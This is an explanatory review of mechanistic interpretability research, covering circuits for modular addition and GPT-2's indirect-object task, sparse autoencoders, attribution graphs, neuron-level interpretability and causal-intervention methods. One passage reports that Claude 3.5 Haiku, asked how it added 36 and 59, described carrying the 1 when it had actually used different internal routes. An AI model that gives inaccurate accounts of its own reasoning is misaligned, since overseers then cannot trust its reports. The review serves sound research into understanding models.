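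Both kinds of network answered every sum correctly, so an accuracy test could not tell them apart. Someone with access to all the scores could have told them apart without examining either network's internals, by checking whether the right answer's score depended on the distance between a and b. But it is hard to see why anyone would have thought of that check before working out the Pizza algorithm.

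Many networks used neither procedure. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues left the other networks for future work.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge the split between Clock and Pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They analysed hundreds of trained networks, as well as two that Zhong and colleagues had released. The inputs to the neurons formed a filled disc in both the supposed Clock networks and the Pizza ones, which is the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. The neurons in both also responded most strongly when a was close to b, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as a mark of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does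 not arise naturally.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 identify any whole number from 0 to 14. Similarly, each dial narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates. The dial with k = 14, for example, leaves candidates eight apart. Together, the dials leave only one candidate.

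These revisions keep the key frequencies and the final scoring step but change the account of how the network combines its two inputs. Nanda and colleagues' ablations could not determine how that step works, because a formula can match a neuron's output without describing how the neuron computes it.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

A similar dispute arose over networks that learned to combine permutations. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two of these reorderings, the network must output the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other. Mathematicians call this multiplication in the group S₅. Unlike in addition, the order of the inputs matters.

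In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network turns each reordering into a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. Modular addition is then a special case in which the matrices represent rotations. Two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in one network's scores. Ablating the part of the neurons' output that matched the product in the more important family raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.8 expected from random guessing. Networks with different random starting weights used different families, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the general method was universal but the details varied.

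Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort the reorderings into classes called cosets, such as all those that put a given object in a given place. Such a neuron fires when the combined reordering definitely does not put, say, object 1 in place 5, and enough of these exclusions leave a single answer. Apart from one very simple family, they found no sign of matrix multiplication.

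Proponents of the coset account also had experimental evidence. In 126 of 128 networks, removing the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. In their account, the contributions of the two inputs must cancel exactly for the right classes. Reversing the sign of one contribution did cut accuracy to 0%, and reversing both left it at 100%. When they replaced the neurons' usual function, which turns negative numbers into zero, with the absolute value, the loss fell. The coset account predicts this improvement, and they argue that the matrix account does not.

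In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. In their combined account, the matrices from the first explanation shuffle a small fixed set of vectors, and this shuffling produces the classes from the second. They checked the account by using it to prove minimum accuracies, and could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks. They say they understand only about half of the networks they trained.

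Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method, and the results were in the same direction as before. Passing those tests was therefore weaker evidence for the coset account than it had seemed. The network had only one hidden layer and mathematicians completely understand the task, so there is good reason to be cautious about explanations of larger networks.

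### A circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known early attempt at a mechanistic explanation of a real language model is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It examines how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads in 12 layers, continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this form, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

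The researchers looked for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out the behaviour. They worked backwards from the answer, using a method they called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the activations along one route out of a head with those from a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, that route mattered.

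The path from input to answer starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Previous-token heads and induction heads deliver the same information by a longer route. Previous-token heads mark the word after the first "John" as having followed that name, and induction heads find the mark when "John" comes up again. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this information and change the queries of the three name-mover heads so that they attend less to "John". The name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name-mover heads lower the right answer's score, possibly to limit the loss from confident mistakes.

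Wang and colleagues found the seventh kind of head unexpectedly. When they knocked out all three name movers, the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit, making 26 heads in all.

They tested how much of the behaviour the circuit recovers by replacing the activations outside it with averages over sentences in which no name was repeated. The gap between the two scores fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the gap. They left the MLPs intact throughout and did not explain what these layers do, although the model could not do the task without them.

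A stricter test showed that the circuit was missing other parts. If a circuit is complete, removing the same heads from it and from the whole model should affect both in the same way. This was true for random sets of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets that would make the two differ, they found some whose removal made the circuit's and the model's preference for the right name differ by 3.09, nearly as much as the intact model's whole preference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads also did well on the basic recovery test, so a circuit can score well on that test and still be incomplete.

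*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that the circuit's measured performance depends heavily on how the experimenter ablates components, so the 87% figure partly reflects the method used. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) largely confirms the roles of the heads but finds that the mechanism differs slightly depending on which name comes first, a distinction earlier work had not made. The backup heads are still a research problem, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses them to test a method for finding components that become active only when others fail.

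*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether the circuit also explains the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 640 of the paper's 60,000 prompts, so the purely behavioural rule "give the name that appears once" agrees with the model about 99% of the time. A mechanistic account has to do better than that rule somewhere, and the errors are an obvious place to look. Wang and colleagues had tried something similar by adding a second "Mary" to the sentence, which made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time.

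### Why these cases were tractable

Barez and colleagues date the work on modular addition and indirect objects to a period when researchers were extending circuit analysis from image models to language models, before newer tools could extract features from models with billions of weights. The arithmetic tasks were good choices because researchers knew the correct answer to every input, could run all the inputs, and could use a mathematical theory of the task to work out which patterns to look for. Stander and colleagues list these advantages but add that the work was still difficult and the circuits were surprising.

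GPT-2 small offered fewer advantages, so Wang and colleagues chose a task that supplied some of the missing ones. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task, notes that success is easy to score because the answer is a single token, and that researchers can vary the names, places and sentence patterns one at a time. Most requests to a language model have no such template and no short correct answer. Even on this task, the approach became harder with a larger model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of those heads did not attend to either name.

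## How much of a large language model can be explained from the inside?

GPT-2 small has so few attention heads that Wang and colleagues could describe their circuit as a list of heads, most with a recognisable role. Many open models now have over a million neurons. For several years most researchers in the field believed that few neurons had a recognisable role, so they looked for other units to describe.

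### Superposition

In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, researchers found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly.

The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five features. Suppose the features' directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the measurement is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbour's, and −0.81 along the other two. Ignoring everything below 0.5 leaves only the active feature. But if two non-neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, they partly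 cancel. Each measures 0.19, while the inactive feature between them measures 0.62. The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active together.

Random directions tend to overlap less as the number of dimensions grows. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, so a network could hold far more than 4,096 features with little interference, provided that only a few are active at a time.

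### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, a second network might be able to recover those directions. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x and encodes it as a much longer list f of feature strengths, most of them zero. It then decodes the list into an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of the table W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both tables and the constants b to minimise

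‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises active features. If λ is zero, the autoencoder can reconstruct x almost perfectly by using thousands of features at once, which explains nothing. If λ is very large, it uses no features.

Researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should find. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description of it. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures.

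The penalty distorts the results. For a single feature of true strength a, minimising (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, the autoencoder records a strength of 3 as 2.5 and anything weaker than 0.5 as zero. Some later designs avoid this by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Barez and colleagues list other failures, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and absorption. Absorption can occur when one feature means "starts with S" and another means "short". Using both for the word "short" incurs a larger penalty than using one, so the autoencoder may build the S direction into the "short" feature. The "starts with S" feature then fails to activate on "short", which nobody would guess from its description.

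Even good features can be hard to use, because autoencoders process one token at a time and a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of feature activations. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tried averaging the activations over a whole turn first. In one test, a model said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest per-token features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the turn-averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking out that turn from ten (74% correct, against 95% for the per-token features).

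### What the autoencoders miss

One way to measure what an autoencoder leaves out is to replace x with x̂ and let the model continue. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that with the best autoencoders of the time, doing this at a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate relies on curves relating computing power to loss. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, agreed with the general point but replied that the right curve is usually hard to find.

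Researchers often report the change in loss itself, which can look small. Bushnaq argues that this figure becomes more misleading as models improve. Destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might not change its outputs much, because the other 5% could be enough for the most common predictions.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only those weights. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, but they shared only about 30% of them. The features that differ may still describe something real, since the same activations can be divided into features in more than one way, but no single run has produced the definitive list of concepts the model uses.

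In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as features from trained transformers. Text has structure that a random network partly preserves, so even in a trained network, a feature that responds only to dates may reflect the text more than anything the network learned.

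### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point but not how the network computes the next ones. A transcoder has a similar encoder and decoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a version in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.

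To explain a single answer, they first run the original model and record where each attention head attends. They then run it again with transcoder features in place of the MLPs and the attention held fixed. Wherever the features do not reproduce an MLP's output exactly, they add an error term equal to the difference, so the final answer is the same as before. With attention fixed, the input to each feature t is a simple sum:

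input to t = Σ a_s w_{s→t} + contributions from tokens, error terms and constants.

Here a_s is the strength of an earlier feature s, and w_{s→t} is the total weight of the routes from s to t. Each product a_s w_{s→t} becomes an arrow in an attribution graph. The researchers remove the weak arrows, group similar features, and then intervene on the original model to check the main routes.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". A second route runs directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California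 features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had worked out the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce "Sacramento".

They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59, and its method resembles neither of the adding machines described earlier. One route estimates the rough size of the sum, while another determines that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the 1 rather than using these two routes.

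Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues say that the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs showed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, partly because of the error terms. Without those terms, the team's best transcoder for a smaller 18-layer model matched that model's top prediction on only about half of a varied set of prompts.

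The graph also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can show that a head moved information from "Dallas" but not why the head attended to "Dallas". Such a graph would miss what the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small, because these heads change where other heads attend.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

Nick Cammarata, who helped find the cat-and-car neuron, now thinks the field misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape common to cats and cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that the late layers of InceptionV1 were hard to read because of flaws in the network's design and weak tools. He retrained the network on the same data with ordinary improvements to its design and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret.

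Cammarata's evidence on language models includes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Neurons in recent models can have negative as well as positive outputs, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI, which used weaker tools on an older model, rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

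The figure depends heavily on what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He sees this as a single concept branching out, but someone else might count two or three. He says the figure also depends on how many weak activations are included, and warns against treating it as precise.

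Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, ran more direct tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Such a model divides its MLPs into blocks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Given the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though the comparison passages were random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

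A neuron always adds the same vector to the running vector, scaled by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined how that vector affects the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and raises the score of "John" in both cases. In their samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

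Neurons can also serve as the parts of a circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. They also traced the steps from city to state to capital through small sets of neurons and changed the model's answer by intervening on them. Researchers can therefore find some of what attribution graphs reveal without training a separate network.

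### Replies to the neuron results

The sparsity figure came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

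The group also questions how Tigges and colleagues counted, because their test left untouched an expert that processes every token. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective partly because each expert receives only certain kinds of token. However, inneratom-ai doubts that the model Goodfire tested works the same way. Bushnaq's warning also applies, since a 2.9% rise in loss could hide damage to abilities that ordinary text seldom requires. The group plans to test the 90% figure.

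In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire results came from. The writer would like to see the same tests on nonsense, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). A description that works on ordinary web text might fail on these, just as a benchmark score might not predict how a model handles them.

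*Media Monitor* also reports more general doubts. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture, and Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch. Cammarata accepts that some readers took the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The new evidence makes it less likely that individual neurons are hopelessly tangled, but combinations seem to be the harder problem because a model's answer depends on many thousands of neurons acting together.

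### Training a network to be readable

Developers could train a network with fewer connections instead of trying to interpret a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing nearly all of a network's weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few inputs and outputs, so a person can follow them.

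One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse network, one early neuron detects quotation marks and another records whether they are single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output forward to determine the closing one. Across the tasks tested, circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks with similar loss.

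Sparse networks need roughly a hundred to a thousand times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They showed that a transformer can be made much easier to read, but their results do not explain the models people already use.

### The Jacobian lens

Some methods translate activations into words without identifying a circuit. The oldest of these, the logit lens, takes the vector at a middle layer and uses it to score every token, as if that vector came from the final layer. It works poorly in early layers because the network has not yet put the information into its final form.

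The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the vector at position t, h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same position or a later one, and E is an average over positions and 1,000 prompts. They multiply an activation by J_ℓ and score the result with the model's own output table, which gives a ranked list of words. The averaging is meant to pick out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later, and not its effect in one particular context.

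In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about an old painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens listed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither word appeared in the output.

The researchers also asked the model to think of a sport and name it, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for "Rugby", the model's answer changed to rugby. In a larger test, they split the model's vectors for various concepts into the part that the lens can express and the rest. The lens part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. But swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest, even after they scaled the two changes to the same size.

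The comparison somewhat favours the lens, because its directions are chosen for their effect on the model's words. Results from other tasks are more informative. According to Anthropic, when researchers suppressed these directions, the model still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning. The directions therefore seem important for complex reasoning, but most of what the model does lies outside them, since they accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations at any layer.

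The basic lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Two later versions improve on it. The R-lens changes how the derivatives are calculated. The J++ lens, described by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and learns to discard the noisy ones. In their early tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either other lens.

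### Asking another model

A list of words may not be enough to describe a plan or a goal. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained one language model, the reader, to answer questions about another model's activations. They inserted an activation into the reader's processing and asked, for example, what the original model had been told to do. They trained the reader on questions with known answers, such as which words came next, and then asked it new kinds of question.

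The reader is a language model, so it can make up a plausible answer even when the activation holds no relevant information. If an activation comes from a conversation about medicine, the reader might guess that the assistant has instructions to be cautious, and the guess might often be right.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, check their descriptions of activations during training. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in place of the list of features.

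A description can produce a good reconstruction even if some of its statements are false. For example, if a description mentions a lemon cake recipe and a writer who is anxious about sugar, the recipe might be enough for a fairly good reconstruction, and the anxiety might be invented. Researchers can delete the mention of anxiety and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. They can also reword the description, because two models trained together might come to use certain words as a private code, which rewording would probably break.

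Other checks work for any method that describes a model's activations in words. If the method gives the same answer for an activation from an unrelated text, the answer is a guess. Researchers can also plant a secret in a model and test whether the method reveals it, or compare a description with the text the model was processing. The strongest check is to change the activation. If a description mentions rugby, changing the activation so that the description mentions tennis instead should change the model's behaviour to match. Even this supports only the tested claim, and the rest of the description could still be wrong.

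### What fraction is explained?

Nobody has a reliable percentage for how much of a whole large model can be explained. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles that have one main function, and the quarter reported for attribution graphs is the share of prompts that gave an insight. The 10% limit for the Jacobian lens is a share of variance, which is not the same as importance. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. There is no agreed way to measure this, so his figure is best read as a judgement.

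The gap between 90% and 0.01% is largely the difference between describing parts and explaining how they work together. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. These neurons form about 41 billion pairs. Many do not interact, but accurate descriptions of the individual neurons would not show which pairs do.

Nanda and colleagues met a stricter standard by replacing most of their small network's neurons with formulas. The equivalent for a large model would be to replace most of its components with values predicted from their descriptions and find that the model still worked. None of the studies here comes close. Tigges and colleagues repaired 73% of the damage from removing a neuron, but only for its strong activations, and errors could add up if they replaced thousands of neurons at once.

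Researchers can therefore explain the main pathway behind some selected answers, such as "Austin", and describe many of the parts that are active when the model gives other answers. For most of what a large model computes, they cannot yet show that their descriptions are enough to reproduce its output. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a full account of this kind, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it now prioritises work that could help with safety sooner.

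## What shows that an internal pattern causes a behaviour?

Saying that a network uses a feature or a circuit is a causal claim, and the evidence for such claims varies greatly in strength. The weakest kind shows only that some information is present in the activations. Researchers get stronger evidence by removing a part, copying activations from one run to another, or predicting the exact output after changing a single value. All of these methods can give the expected result for the wrong reason.

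### Probes and their controls

A probe's success can overstate how much information the activations carry, because the probe itself learns during training. A flexible probe might memorise that "cat" is a noun and "ran" is a verb, in which case the activations need only identify the word.

In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task. The researcher gives each word a fixed, arbitrary label, such as type 3 for "cat" and type 7 for "ran", and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels have no pattern, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the arbitrary labels. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on the control task, its selectivity is only 2 points, and the 97% is weak evidence about the network.

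Even a highly selective probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Amnesic probing tests this by erasing the property and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. In a common method described by Millière and Buckner, a researcher who wants to erase whether a noun is singular or plural trains a simple probe to tell the two apart. The probe picks out a direction in activation space, and the researcher deletes that direction from every activation. A new probe may still find traces of the property along another direction, so the researcher repeats the process until new probes do no better than guessing. If the network now makes more mistakes in matching verbs to subjects, it was probably using the deleted information. The deleted directions may have carried other information as well, so a fair comparison also measures the effect of deleting the same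 number of random directions.

Researchers can also reverse the information instead of deleting it. Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT, using sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb. They altered the activations so that BERT treated a word outside the clause as if it were inside, or vice versa, and BERT's choice of verb changed as English grammar predicts. This comes closer to what many philosophers require before saying that an activation represents something. In Millière and Buckner's summary, the activation must carry the information, affect behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be able to be wrong. An ordinary probe tests only whether the activation carries the information.

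### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation doesn't require a probe, but the researcher must choose a replacement for the disabled component's output, such as zero, an average, or the value from another input. This choice can change the result, as with the circuit in GPT-2 small.

Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in one respect. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" but replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", that component's activation can determine the answer.

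Patching can go in either direction, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls noising and denoising. Noising puts an activation from an altered input into a normal run to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a normal activation into an altered run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose two heads both copy "Mary" to the output, and either would be enough. Disabling one head changes nothing, but restoring either one to an altered run brings "Mary" back. A researcher who only ablated heads one at a time would therefore miss both. If the model instead needs both heads, disabling either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring just one does not repair it.

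*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that later parts of large language models can compensate for a disabled component. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small, for example, become active only after other components are disabled. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing in normal use.

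### Testing a whole procedure

Causal abstraction tests a more detailed claim, that a network follows a particular procedure with particular intermediate values. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that it first stores s = a + b and then adds c. For a base input of (1, 2, 3), s would be 3, and for a source input of (4, 5, 6), it would be 9. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on the base input but replaces the activations thought to hold s with those from the source run. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

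An output of 12 is not yet good evidence for the hypothesis, because the network would also output 12 if those activations held b + c (1 + 11) or a + c (10 + 2). With a source of (4, 6, 8), the output would instead be 13 if the activations held a + b, 15 if they held b + c, and 14 if they held a + c. The researcher therefore needs many pairs, including some for which rival hypotheses predict different outputs.

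The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the procedure's answer) / (all swaps tested).

A score of 1 means that the network and the procedure responded alike to every swap tested.

The researcher also has to find the activations that hold s, which may not be a single neuron. Suppose the adding network has two neurons, one holding s + c and the other s − c, and outputs the value of the first. The base input gives (6, 0) and the source gives (15, 3). Swapping the first neuron changes the output to 15, and swapping the second leaves it at 6. But the average of the two neurons is s. Changing that average from 3 to 9, while keeping their difference the same, gives (12, 6) and an output of 12.

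Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for such combinations automatically. It learns a rotation R of the activation space, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back:

ĥ = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source]

Here h_base and h_source are the activations from the two runs, and ĥ is the activation that replaces h_base. The matrix I leaves every coordinate unchanged, and D keeps only the coordinates to be swapped. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R until the network gives the answers the proposed procedure predicts. The researcher then calculates IIA on new pairs.

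Makelov and colleagues used DAS to study how GPT-2 small tracks which name came first in sentences about Mary and John. They searched the running vector at the final word, just after the S-inhibition heads, and found one direction that seemed to carry this information. When they swapped the vector's value along this direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, the model chose the wrong name 74.8% of the time. Further experiments on the later heads supported the view that the model uses this direction.

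### The right output by the wrong route

DAS searches for any change that produces the desired output, and it can find one that the network never makes in normal use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that returns its input, x. It has three internal values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The input reaches the output through h₃, and h₁ has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

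A base input of 1 gives internal values (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Replacing the base's component along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ with the source's gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A researcher would expect this output if the direction carried the input. But the difference between the two inputs along this direction came from h₁, which has no effect on the output, and the swap converted it into a change in h₂, which the network never uses in normal operation.

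Makelov and colleagues found something similar in an MLP in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had judged unimportant for choosing the name. Swapping the MLP's entire activation slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. Swapping one direction found by DAS reduced that preference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. If the network had been using the direction, removing a part with no effect of its own should have made little difference.

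*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept, and that the practical examples result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested the directions. The tiny network shows why the definition is contentious. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that its internal values could be described in rotated coordinates, which would make the supposedly false direction the genuine one. They think the distinction between false and genuine directions is more meaningful in a real transformer, where a similar rotation would have to mix values from different components.

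A simple comparison can reveal many suspicious cases without settling that dispute. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the effect of a learned direction with that of copying the whole activation at the same place. It proves that if an activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, the parts' effects add up to the effect of the whole, at least for small changes. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction. In the tiny network, the learned direction raises the output by 4, h₃ raises it by 4, and the remaining direction lowers it by 4, so copying everything raises it by 4.

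Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions for 78 tasks in six small models. At 16,489 of the 18,221 places where the activations could differ between the two inputs, copying the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation. In one film review, copying the whole activation at a verb produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while copying the DAS direction produced 86%. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead of to change the answer as much as possible. A large effect may therefore reflect the training goal more than the network. Comparing the two effects does not expose every false direction, because in the tiny network the false direction and the whole activation have the same effect.

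### Activations outside their normal range

A swap combines parts of two runs, which may create an activation that no real input would produce. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swaps eventually leave the normal range for nearly every shape that range can take. They also observed shifts away from normal activations with DAS, sparse autoencoders and a simpler patching method. They note that some published experiments multiplied a feature's value by as much as 15.

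An unusual activation does no harm if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. It can mislead researchers if it activates a normally inactive pathway, because the network may then produce the expected answer through a process it doesn't otherwise use. Grant and colleagues reduced these shifts from normal activations by adding a penalty to the training of DAS. But the penalty applies to harmless shifts too, and the size of a shift may be a poor guide to whether it matters.

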